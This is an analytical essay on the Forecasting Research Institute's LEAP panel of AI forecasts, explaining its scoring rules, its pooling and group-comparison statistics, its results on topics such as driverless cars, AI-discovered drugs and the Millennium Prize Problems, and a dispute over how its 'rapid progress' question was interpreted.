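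Where no outside evidence exists, FRI uses dynamic resolution. On the resolution date, it asks the panelists for a "nowcast", their best estimate of the current true value. The work-hours question could be resolved this way. FRI will use a new edition of the St. Louis study if there is one, taking the midpoint if the study gives a range. Otherwise it will look for a similar national survey, and ask for a nowcast only if it finds none. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ezra Karger and others in which experts' combined estimates of this kind held up well in hindsight. I would trust a nowcast less for work hours, because panelists would be estimating something nobody had recently measured, and many would probably start from the same outdated figures.

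Nowcasts also create a conflict of interest. A panelist who forecast 30% in 2025 would gain if the panel's 2030 estimate was near 30%, so he has a reason to push it toward that number. FRI therefore plans to reward honest nowcasts, probably with an intersubjective metric, which scores a person's answer by comparing it with others' answers. FRI may also use such metrics to combine the panel's forecasts into a final value, as a third way of settling questions.

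FRI is considering reciprocal scoring as one of its metrics. Each person predicts what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say, and scores better the closer the prediction is to that group's median. If the two groups can't communicate, and each expects the other to look for the truth, the best way to predict the other group's answer is to work out the right one. Choice matching, another candidate, asks people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Part of each person's reward depends on how well the people who gave the same answer predicted the others' answers.

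Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. An employee of an AI laboratory who has seen an unreleased model might be sure that a test score will be high, but if the others haven't seen the model, the employee does best by predicting their lower number. On the other hand, forecasts can be scored this way without waiting until 2040. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include intersubjective measures among five kinds of evidence for identifying good forecasters when questions take years to resolve.

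It isn't entirely clear where FRI already uses these metrics. Murphy and colleagues write that no question in the first three waves uses intersubjective resolution. But in the second wave's question about AI's cognitive limitations, FRI tells panelists that an intersubjective metric will encourage truthful forecasts. Perhaps FRI means to resolve that question by counting what experts say in January 2031, and to use the metric only for rewards. Panelists could reasonably have been unsure what they were being rewarded for.

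### The scoring rules

When FRI settles a question with outside evidence or a nowcast, it scores each of the three forms of answer with a different rule. Lower scores are better under all three rules.

| Form of answer | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | Brier score | (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't |
| Quantile x at level q | Quantile (pinball) loss | q(y − x) if the outcome y is at or above x; (1 − q)(x − y) if y is below x |
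| Point estimate x | Squared error | (x − y)², where y is the outcome |

These rules are "proper", which means that people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, a forecaster might think an event has a 60% chance. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if she reports 60%, and 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33 if she reports 90%.

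When forecasts are scored by squared error, a forecaster's best answer is the average of the values she thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. This average can be quite different from her median. If she sees a 90% chance that a share will be 10% and a 10% chance that it will be 80%, she should report 17%, although 10% is both her median and by far the most likely value. So a point estimate scored this way and a median forecast don't measure the same thing.

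The quantile loss is less intuitive. Suppose a panelist thinks the share of work hours in 2030 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Her true 25th percentile is 10%, since a quarter of that range lies below it. At the 25% level, the loss is 0.75 for each point her answer is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. Her expected loss is the chance of each kind of error times its average size times its loss per point, summed over the two kinds.

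| Answer | Outcome lower: chance and average gap | Outcome higher: chance and average gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5%, 2.5 points | 87.5%, 17.5 points | 4.06 |
| 10% | 25%, 5 points | 75%, 15 points | 3.75 |
| 15% | 37.5%, 7.5 points | 62.5%, 12.5 points | 4.06 |
| 20% | 50%, 10 points | 50%, 10 points | 5.00 |

The truthful answer has the lowest expected loss, whatever the shape of the forecaster's beliefs. For the 25th percentile, raising the answer slightly adds three times as much loss if the outcome is lower as it removes if the outcome is higher. Raising it therefore reduces expected loss only while a higher outcome is more than three times as likely as a lower one, so expected loss is lowest where the chance of a lower outcome is exactly 25%. For the 75th percentile the penalties are reversed, and for the median they are equal.

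Raw scores are not comparable between questions, because an error of 20 billion dollars is not equivalent to an error of 20 percentage points. FRI therefore adjusts the scores for each question's difficulty and scale before it awards prizes. Murphy and colleagues left the full method for a later update when they described the first three waves, so panelists knew how FRI would score each answer but not exactly how it would combine the scores. People who join late have a smaller chance of a prize, in proportion to the share of the questions they answer, but answering an extra question can never reduce anyone's chance.

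### Why prizes can reward extreme answers

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty if people want the best expected score, but someone who wants to win a prize may prefer to gamble on an extreme forecast. Suppose 100 panelists all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and FRI gives one large prize for the best score on it, drawing lots to break ties. If everyone is honest, each has a 1% chance of winning. But if one of them says 100% instead, he has a 60% chance of beating all the others. His expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.24 to 0.40, but this doesn't reduce his chance of winning because only the best score earns a prize.

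Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing work by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler. Scoring people on many questions reduces it, because someone who gambles on every question will usually lose some of the bets. This helps less in LEAP, where the outcomes of many questions depend on how fast AI improves. A panelist who answers every question as if progress will be extremely fast could do well on many of them if that one guess is right. FRI could remove the temptation to gamble by paying everyone in proportion to their accuracy, although the same money spread over hundreds of people might be too little to motivate anyone.

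A few gamblers would hardly change LEAP's main results, the median forecasts, but they would have more effect on its measure of how much the experts disagree.

### Pooling the forecasts

A median doesn't show how uncertain the experts are, so Murphy and colleagues also combine everyone's quantiles into a pooled distribution. They first fit a probability curve to each panelist's quantiles. For a percentage, which can't go below 0 or above 100, they use a Beta curve. For a quantity with only one limit, such as dollars of investment, they use a Gamma curve. Both curves have two adjustable parameters, so they usually can't match three quantiles exactly, and a computer finds the closest fit.

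The pooled distribution is a mixture of these curves. It works like choosing a panelist at random, with the survey weights setting each person's chance of selection, and then drawing a value from that person's curve. After many draws, the values are spread out for two reasons. Each panelist is unsure, and the panelists disagree with one another. A result known as the law of total variance separates these two sources exactly:

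Total variance = average of the panelists' own variances + variance of the panelists' means

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the panel has two equally weighted members. An economist expects generative AI to assist 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and an engineer expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 10.

1. Their own variances are 5² = 25 and 10² = 100, which average 62.5. This is the uncertainty within forecasters.
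2. Their means are 10 and 30, each 10 points from the overall mean of 20, so the variance of the means is 10² = 100. This is the disagreement between forecasters.
3. The total variance is 162.5. About 38% of it comes from uncertainty and 62% from disagreement.

Across the questions in the first three waves that asked for quantiles, 49% of the variance in the experts' forecasts came from each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between forecasters. About half the variance would therefore remain even if the experts agreed completely on their central forecasts. This split varies a good deal by question and group.

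| Question | Group | Within forecasters | Between forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quantile questions | Experts | 49% | 51% |
| All quantile questions | Public | 37% | 63% |
| Work hours, 2025 | Experts | 65% | 35% |
| Work hours, 2030 | Experts | 53% | 47% |
| Sales of AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | Experts | 41% | 59% |
| Sales of AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | Experts | 48% | 52% |
| Self-driving taxi trips, 2030 | Experts | 53% | 47% |
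| Self-driving taxi trips, 2030 | Superforecasters | 52% | 48% |
| Self-driving taxi trips, 2030 | Public | 34% | 66% |

For work hours, the pooled distribution's standard deviation rises from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 for 2030. Multiplying the variances by the shares in the table shows that the variance from experts' own uncertainty grows about twelvefold, and the variance from disagreement between them about twentyfold. On the drug question, by contrast, disagreement makes up more of the variance for the earlier date, possibly because people who interpret "AI-discovered" differently already disagree about which of today's drugs count.

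The public's 37% doesn't by itself show that ordinary people are overconfident. Members of the public did tend to give narrower ranges on the taxi question, where their median low and high answers were 15 points apart and the experts' were 27 points apart. But they also expected far fewer self-driving taxis, and a narrower range is natural around a smaller number. FRI plans to test for overconfidence properly by comparing how often outcomes fall inside each group's ranges.

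The split between uncertainty and disagreement also depends on the parts of each curve that panelists never described. Their answers show where the lowest and highest quarters of their probability begin, but not how it is spread within those quarters, and variance depends heavily on extreme values. Suppose a panelist's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for work hours are 9%, 18% and 28%. She might put a quarter of her probability on each of 5%, 14%, 23% and 32%, which gives a variance of about 101. If she thinks AI could take over most office work, she might instead move 10 percentage points of probability from 32% to 80%. Her variance would then be about 438, but her three answers would be the same and FRI would fit the same curve.

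Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails, and they also publish the spread of the raw answers. This problem is more serious for AI than for an ordinary question, because much of the argument is about outcomes that most people consider unlikely. A panelist who thinks there is a 10% chance of drastic change can't express that with a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Asking for a 95th percentile too would help, but it would add three more numbers to a question like work hours.

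Murphy and colleagues also caution against treating the pooled distribution as the best available forecast. They cite Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting, who showed that mixing forecasts this way spoils calibration even if each forecast was well calibrated. The mixture tends to be too wide because the experts' disagreement adds to its spread, even when their combined knowledge would justify a narrower range. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. That range fairly represents the spread of expert opinion, but it shouldn't be read as having a 50% chance of containing the answer.

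## The first three waves: experts, superforecasters and the public compared

FRI ran the first three waves in the summer and autumn of 2025. The first covered AI progress in general, the second AI in science, and the third how people and businesses adopt AI. The table gives the median forecasts on the main questions. "Similar" marks forecasts that Murphy and colleagues describe as similar to the experts'.

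| Question | Year | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 2030 | 75% | Similar | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 18% | Similar | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Private investment in AI worldwide | 2030 | $260 billion | Similar | $183 billion |
| US electricity used for AI | 2030 | 7% | 6% | Similar |
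| US electricity used for AI | 2040 | 12% | 10% | Similar |
| Sales of new US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs | 2030 | 5% | Similar | Similar |
| Sales of new US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs | 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 2030 | 20% | Similar | Similar |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 2040 | 60% | Similar | Similar |

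Most of these forecasts are far above the levels when they were made. FRI estimated that driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024 and that AI used about 1% of the country's electricity. At 7%, AI would use one and a half times as much electricity as all American data centres did at the time of the survey. Three quarters of experts put AI's share in 2030 at 5% or more, so even experts with relatively low forecasts expected a big increase.

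The median expert also expects 15% of American adults to tell pollsters in 2030 that they use AI at least daily for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships, up from 6% in 2025, and 30% to say so in 2040. Many experts with high forecasts cited loneliness. One with a low forecast thought that about a quarter of adults go to therapy and expected AI companionship to level off at about that share.

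On FrontierMath, experts expected the best score to rise from 19% to 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Optimists and pessimists both based their arguments on an S-shaped curve, on which scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Optimists thought the fast part was still to come, while pessimists thought it was over. On the standard version of this curve, scores rise fastest halfway to the ceiling, so the fast part could be over at 19% only if the ceiling were no higher than about 38%. The best score for 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

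The forecast that investment will double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030 is cautious, because it implies growth of about 12% a year, compared with over 30% in the past. One panelist calculated that even linear growth would give $355 billion. Those with low forecasts often expected an AI bubble to burst. The figure covers only private investment in AI start-ups, so it leaves out most of what large listed companies spend on data centres.

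The median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of experts expect a loss of more than 4%, and another quarter expect a gain of more than 5%. None of the three groups expects large losses in blue-collar or service jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could raise overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. FRI did not ask about unemployment, but white-collar employment seems unlikely to grow by 2% if unemployment rises that much.

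### Measuring the difference between two groups

The medians of two groups can differ by chance, especially when the groups are small. Murphy and colleagues therefore use the Mann-Whitney test and Cliff's delta. Both start by comparing every person in one group with every person in the other and counting how often each group has the higher forecast.

Suppose three experts forecast 10%, 20% and 40% for driverless trips, and three superforecasters forecast 5%, 8% and 25%. That makes nine pairs.

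| | Superforecaster at 5% | Superforecaster at 8% | Superforecaster at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert at 10% | Expert higher | Expert higher | Expert lower |
| Expert at 20% | Expert higher | Expert higher | Expert lower |
| Expert at 40% | Expert higher | Expert higher | Expert higher |

The expert is higher in seven pairs and lower in two. Cliff's delta is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs, (7 − 2) ÷ 9 = 0.56. It would be 1 if every expert were above every superforecaster, −1 if every expert were below every superforecaster, and 0 if experts were higher in as many pairs as they were lower.

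The Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the group labels meant nothing. There are 20 ways to split six people into two groups of three, and in eight of them one group is higher in at least seven pairs, so the p-value is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40. FRI calls a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so this one isn't significant. Groups this small can't produce a significant result, because even if all three experts were above all three superforecasters, the p-value would be 0.10. With 30 people in each group and the same delta of 0.56, it would be below 0.001.

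Neither statistic accounts for how far apart two forecasts are. If the expert at 40% in the example had said 90%, both statistics would stay the same. This stops a few extreme answers from deciding the result, but it also means a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter in practice.

Murphy and colleagues report that, across all the forecasts they compared, a randomly chosen expert is 9.8% more likely than a randomly chosen superforecaster to predict faster progress, over and above chance. This figure is a Cliff's delta, which is easy to misread when given as a percentage. Ignoring ties, it means the expert predicts faster progress in about 55% of pairs and the superforecaster in about 45%.

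### The main comparison

The comparison covers 68 forecasts from 14 questions. Murphy and colleagues left out questions such as the one about jobs, where a higher number doesn't clearly mean more AI progress. They counted each combination of date and quantile as a separate forecast, so FrontierMath, with three dates and three quantiles, supplies nine, while a question about AI in scientific papers supplies only one.

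| Compared with the experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 69% | 9% |
| Less progress | 26% | 71% |
| More progress | 4% | 21% |
| Overall Cliff's delta (positive if experts expect more progress) | 0.098 | 0.16 |

For the superforecasters, these percentages correspond to 47, 18 and 3 forecasts. All three forecasts of more progress are about AI-discovered drugs in 2040 (the low, middle and high quantiles). Six of the 18 forecasts of less progress are about driverless cars. These two questions account for nine of the 21 significant differences and also have the most striking gaps.

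### Driverless cars

FRI asked what share of American ride-hailing trips would use cars that can drive themselves without human help, at least in certain places or conditions. For 2030, the median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. The delta was 0.37, which means that in random pairs of one expert and one superforecaster, the expert's forecast is higher roughly two times out of three.

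The gap is proportionally larger for 2027, when the experts expect 7% and the superforecasters 2%. From 2027 to 2030, the superforecasters' median grows fourfold and the experts' less than threefold. So both groups expect driverless cars to keep spreading after 2027, and they disagree mostly about how far the cars will have spread by then.

One panelist's calculation helps explain both forecasts. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the country, had about 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 by 2026. If its fleet kept growing at that rate, by a factor of 2.3 a year, it would have 8,200 cars at the end of 2027, enough for 1.4% of all trips, and 104,000 at the end of 2030, enough for 18%. The superforecasters' 2% for 2027 is close to what Waymo would reach alone. Reaching 7% by then would require a large contribution from other companies, and this panelist raised the forecast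 because Tesla already had the factories to build cars in large numbers.

For 2030, the experts' forecast of 20% is close to the Waymo calculation, and the superforecasters' 8% is well below it. But if the fleet grew by a factor of 1.9 a year after 2026 instead of 2.3, Waymo would have about 8% of trips in 2030. A modest disagreement about yearly growth is therefore enough to produce the whole gap between the two groups.

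Panelists who forecast slower growth argued that Waymo has to adapt its system to each region, down to individual intersections, and that it had started in cities with little snow or ice. They also said that its rides cost 30% to 40% more than Uber's or Lyft's, and that drivers would resist losing their jobs. Many distrusted the industry's promises, and one wrote that "at every point in the past this has seemed much closer than in actuality."

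The last argument might appeal particularly to superforecasters, who trained by predicting political and economic events, where announced changes often come late or not at all. However, Murphy and colleagues sort the rationales by how high the forecast was, not by which group the forecaster belonged to, so they don't establish why superforecasters gave lower forecasts.

### Drugs discovered with AI

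Superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to make up a larger share of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040 than experts did, with median forecasts of 45% and 25% respectively. If we paired each expert with each superforecaster, the superforecaster's forecast would be higher in about six in ten pairs (delta = −0.23). The two groups' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 did not differ significantly.

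The time it takes to develop a drug probably explains why the groups agreed about the early dates. FRI counts drugs that regulators approved in the year before each date, and panelists put the usual time from first trials to approval at about ten years. Most drugs approved around 2030 would have entered trials around 2020, before the AI methods in question existed. Drugs approved around 2040 would have entered trials around 2030, so the 2040 forecast depends mainly on how drug companies work around 2030, unless AI also makes trials and approval much faster.

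One panelist with a low forecast started from an estimate that 9% of drugs entering trials were already AI-discovered. Assuming that approval takes ten years and that these drugs do slightly better in trials, the panelist expected them to make up a little over 9% of new approvals in ten years. Panelists with high forecasts expected AI to become a standard tool in every drug laboratory, so that nearly all new drugs would count as AI-discovered. That could happen even if AI were not especially good at finding drugs, since a company could use it routinely at an essential step and still produce drugs no better than before.

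The definition may therefore explain part of the gap. FRI counts a drug if its development relied significantly on AI, in processes that probably would not have happened without the capabilities AI has gained since 2022. Someone who reads this broadly can give a very high forecast while expecting only moderate technical progress. That would help explain why superforecasters were more cautious than experts about driverless cars and AI's electricity use but more optimistic about drugs. Superforecasters also spent twice as long on the surveys, so they may have read the definition more closely, though this is only a guess.

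Superforecasters also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them forecast 15% or less for 2040, and another quarter forecast 70% or more. Measuring sales rather than the number of drugs adds to the uncertainty, because a single very successful drug can bring in a large share of a year's sales.

The gap could also be partly luck. With groups of this size, a delta of 0.23 gives a p-value of about 0.006. That would be strong evidence for a single question, but the 68 forecasts cover about 30 combinations of question and date. If the groups agreed on everything and these combinations were independent, the chance of at least one gap this large would be about one in six. The chance is lower in practice because people's answers to different questions are related. The driverless gap is much too large for luck to explain.

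### Do the groups "mostly agree"?

Murphy and colleagues conclude that experts and superforecasters "mostly agree". The two groups showed no significant difference on 69% of forecasts, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because real differences can go undetected, especially with only 60 superforecasters on the panel.

A standard formula shows how much harder. If two groups of m and n people hold the same views, chance alone typically produces a delta of about √((m + n + 1) / 3mn). A delta has to be about twice that size to be significant. The table applies the formula to the second wave's 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

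| Comparison | Delta that chance typically produces | Delta needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and superforecasters | 0.083 | 0.16 |
| Experts and public | 0.039 | 0.08 |

With only 58 superforecasters and a thousand members of the public, a difference from the experts must be about twice as large for superforecasters as for the public before FRI counts it. On a single question, a gap of 0.098, the superforecasters' overall delta, would be significant for the public but not for superforecasters. The superforecasters' 69% and the public's 9% therefore exaggerate the contrast between the two groups. The overall deltas, 0.098 for superforecasters and 0.16 for the public, are easier to compare because they don't automatically change with group size. The public's delta probably still understates how far the public differs from experts on a typical question, since its forecasts were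 sometimes above the experts' and sometimes below, and these differences partly cancel.

Showing that two groups agree requires choosing the largest difference that would be unimportant, then ruling out anything larger. The comparison between experts and superforecasters comes close to meeting this standard on some questions. For AI-discovered drugs in 2030, the delta is 0.037, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.20. This range rules out a large difference but not a moderate one.

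Counting 68 forecasts also overstates the amount of evidence. A superforecaster who doubts that driverless cars will spread will give low answers for both dates and all three quantiles, so one opinion is counted six times. Counting questions would be more informative. Murphy and colleagues mention four on which superforecasters expected less (driverless cars, electricity, AI's overall effect on society, and the chance of very rapid progress) and one on which they expected more. They describe the forecasts as similar on most of the others, including FrontierMath, work hours, investment and the Millennium Prize Problems. That still supports "mostly agree", but the conclusion is based on 14 questions.

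The tests also use unweighted answers, but this probably matters little. Weighting lowered the experts' forecasts slightly on average in all three waves, which suggests that the experts would be a little closer to the superforecasters in weighted tests.

On the evidence so far, the medians mostly agree, though superforecasters tend to expect somewhat less. This agreement is on the subjects FRI asked about, which were largely test scores, money and adoption. In the first three waves, FRI did not ask whether AI would cause a catastrophe by the end of the century, which was where the groups had differed most in the 2022 tournament.

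### Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy

Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the forecasts of the four professions. They compared all six pairs of professions on the same 68 forecasts, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference. These results give little support to the common claims that economists are sceptical about AI and that employees of AI companies are the most enthusiastic.

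If the professions held identical views, about 5% of the comparisons, or 20, would be significant by chance. Murphy and colleagues consider the 32 significant results similar to that number. The excess of 12 is hard to interpret because the comparisons overlap in the same way as before and false positives can cluster.

These groups are also small. In the second wave, the Forecasting Research Institute had 63 computer scientists, 57 industry employees, 60 economists and 97 policy experts. For a difference between the economists and the industry employees to be significant, delta has to reach about 0.21, which means one group has the higher forecast in about 60% of pairs. Economists could therefore be mildly more sceptical than industry employees on every question, and this method would miss the difference on most of them. The result does make a large, general divide between the professions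 unlikely.

People within each profession disagree a lot, and knowing someone's job doesn't help much in predicting their views. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look instead for "schools of thought", groups of panelists who give similar answers across many questions.

### The public

Members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. The gap is especially clear for the use of AI at work, where the public's median forecast for 2030 was 10% and the experts' was 18% (delta = 0.29). Experts expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to mention AI methods in their abstracts by 2030, up from about 3% in 2022, while the public expected just over 20%. Only 6% of the public thought models would score 90% or more on FrontierMath by 2030, compared with 23% of experts.

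The public expected more than the experts on some questions. Its median forecast for the share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 was 2.5%, above the experts' 1.6%, but its forecast for 2040 was lower, at 15% compared with 25%. Experts may have been more aware of how long trials and approval take, which would lower their 2027 forecast without ruling out a large rise later. The public also gave slightly more weight to a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* criticised that question, and FRI then described it differently.

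The public's forecasts also vary less from one item to another. In the second wave, panelists estimated what share of LEAP's experts would still call each of seven weaknesses a serious limitation of AI at the end of 2030.

| Weakness | Experts' median forecast |
|---|---|
| Judging and correcting its own thinking, and continuing to learn | 55% |
| Dealing with the physical world | 50% |
| Handling tasks unlike those in its training | 50% |
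| Inventing false information | 35% |
| Shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding | 30% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% |
| Long-term memory | 20% |

The public's medians for all seven problems were between 25% and 35%. Experts evidently saw more difference between them. They thought engineers were already making progress on memory, for example, but many said nobody knew how to make a model reliably notice what it doesn't know. The experts could still be wrong, and they disagreed a good deal among themselves. For the physical world, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 30% to 75%.

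Murphy and colleagues checked whether the public's low forecasts might just reflect carelessness or a poor understanding of the questions. They took 832 members of the public who had answered 24 short-term questions in an earlier FRI study, on subjects such as the weather and Meta's share price, and split them into a more accurate half and a less accurate half. On LEAP's 68 forecasts, the more accurate half expected significantly less progress than the other half in 28% of cases and significantly more in 22%, with no significant difference in the rest. If carelessness explained the low forecasts, the more accurate half should have forecast consistently more progress. The check is less informative about understanding, because someone can be good at forecasting the weather and still know little about AI.

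### What divides high and low forecasts on the Millennium Prize Problems

The groups' median forecasts for the seven Millennium Prize Problems are similar, but individual experts disagree widely. The median expert's forecast rises from 10% for the end of 2027 to 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts said about 30% or less and another quarter said about 81% or more. Their rationales, written in August and September 2025, show that they disagreed about several things.

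The experts disagreed partly because they trusted different people. Many with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" one of the problems and might do so within a year or eighteen months. Press reports later identified it as the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Most experts with low forecasts ignored this claim or dismissed it because the company had an interest in optimism. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who said that June, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious".

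They also disagreed about whether success on easier mathematics predicts success on the hardest. The optimists cited gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and rapid gains on FrontierMath. A mathematician replied that olympiad problems are meant for gifted teenagers to solve in an afternoon using known techniques, while someone can spend an entire career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Others noted that AI models were still solving fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

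This stems from a disagreement about what a solution would require. The pessimists thought that the remaining problems need new concepts and that the models of 2025 could only recombine techniques they had already learned. Several thought that AI would need an entirely new design. The optimists answered that computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics easier to train on than most subjects, and that mathematicians would be working alongside the models. One cited the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it by reducing the problem to a very large number of cases and having a computer check them. An AI that did a comparable share of the work on a prize problem might count as substantial help even if a person came up with the central idea.

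Many pessimists also justified low forecasts by citing the historical record of one solution in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes, but that rate doesn't lead to especially low forecasts. If solutions come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more, by any method, is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's forecasts for the two earlier dates are almost the same, which would make sense for someone who thought AI would play a substantial part in any solution without making one much more likely. Only the median expert's 60% forecast for 2040 clearly implies that AI will make solutions come faster. The past rate is very uncertain, though, because it comes from a single event.

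Some of the disagreement was about FRI's question rather than about AI. To count as substantial help, AI must contribute something that people would probably not have produced without it. Experts with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of the work, while those with low forecasts read the rule more strictly. Many pessimists also pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and that it waited more than seven years in the one case so far. They concluded that a positive answer by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible, however good AI became.

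The waiting period can't explain much of the spread for 2040, because it leaves more than a decade for someone to find a solution. Disagreement about whether AI can do original mathematics probably matters more for that date. One panelist also put the chance that anyone could solve any of the problems at no more than 60%, so even complete confidence in AI would not have raised that panelist's forecast above the experts' median.

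## The dispute over the "rapid progress" question

In the first wave, FRI described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked how the panel would choose between them. It later used the answers to argue that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Within days of publication, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that FRI had misdescribed what the answers meant.

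### The three scenarios

All three scenarios concern what AI systems can do, whether or not people use them for it. A capability counts only if the system is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than the professional would for the same working time. The full descriptions take up more than two pages of the paper by Murphy and colleagues, and the table shows the parts that are easiest to compare.

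| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a solution to a hard problem | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research done in months, weeks or days |
| Freelance programming | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
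| Household robots | Make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Cars | None that can drive everywhere | Robotaxis that go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis 99.9% safer than human drivers |

FRI told panelists to answer based on overall progress, even if they expected slow progress in some areas and rapid progress in others. It then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". FRI will hold that vote in December 2030 to settle the question.

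FRI also told panelists that the voters would be 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry employees and 35% policy experts. Of the 339 experts it reported in November 2025, only 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. FRI promised to recruit a new panel with the original mix if the composition changed significantly, so it may have to do that. The professions' forecasts differ so little that the mix probably won't affect the result much.

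| Group | Average forecast for "rapid" | Middle half of forecasts | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 23% | 10% to 30% | 50% or more |
| Superforecasters | 14% | 5% to 19% | 35% or more |
| Public | 26% | 12% to 35% | 50% or more |

The experts' average for "slow" was 28%, which leaves about 49% for "moderate". All three groups expected "moderate" to get the most votes. FRI reported averages here instead of medians because each person's three answers add up to 100%, and averages preserve that total.

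When Murphy and colleagues published these results, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. In its online announcement, FRI left out "most closely match" and reported a 23% chance of rapid progress.

### Why a share of the panel is not a probability

Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, pointed out that panelists had forecast how a vote would split, but FRI had reported their answers as the chance of an event. The two numbers can be very different. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election.

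In December, the pseudonymous user titotal took up the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which separates three questions that are easy to confuse.

- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

FRI asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario. Murphy and colleagues described the answers in a footnote as the probability that panelists would choose a scenario, but in the main text they treated the answers as the probability of the scenario itself.

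Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She is 90% sure that the panel will pick "rapid" if it happens, and she sees a 20% chance that the panel will pick it by mistake if it doesn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%, well above her 23% for rapid progress.

The share of votes is a different number again. According to titotal, FRI scores this question by squared error, so a forecaster's best answer is the average share she expects:

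Expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if it happens, and b is the share that will choose "rapid" if it doesn't. People with very different views about AI can give the same answer.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share if it happens (a) | Share if it doesn't (b) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
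| Anna | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| Ben | 23% | 97% | 1% | 23% |
| Carla | 60% | 35% | 5% | 23% |

Anna is certain that rapid progress won't happen, but she thinks nearly a quarter of the panelists are enthusiasts who will say it has. Ben expects the panel to be almost unanimous either way, so he forecasts 23% even though he thinks that result is impossible. Carla thinks rapid progress is likely, but she expects most panelists to deny it because robots still won't be able to do plumbing repairs.

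A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is unlikely will give a higher answer if she expects some of the panel to choose wrongly whether or not progress is rapid. If she expects a tenth of the panel to choose wrongly, an answer of 23% means she gives rapid progress a chance of about 16%, and if she expects a fifth to, it means 5%.

### Which question people answered

Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. titotal suspects that many gave their own probability instead, because they had to read several pages of scenarios with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said on the forum that he had made this mistake.

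Some rationales that Murphy and colleagues published support the suspicion. One panelist explained a forecast by citing a 35% chance of AI that could do all remote work by the end of 2030, which is a belief about AI rather than the panel. Another did consider the vote and predicted that opinion would "remain divided regardless of actual capabilities" because AI would be excellent at some tasks and strangely bad at similar ones. A third argued that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years, although FRI had told panelists to ignore adoption.

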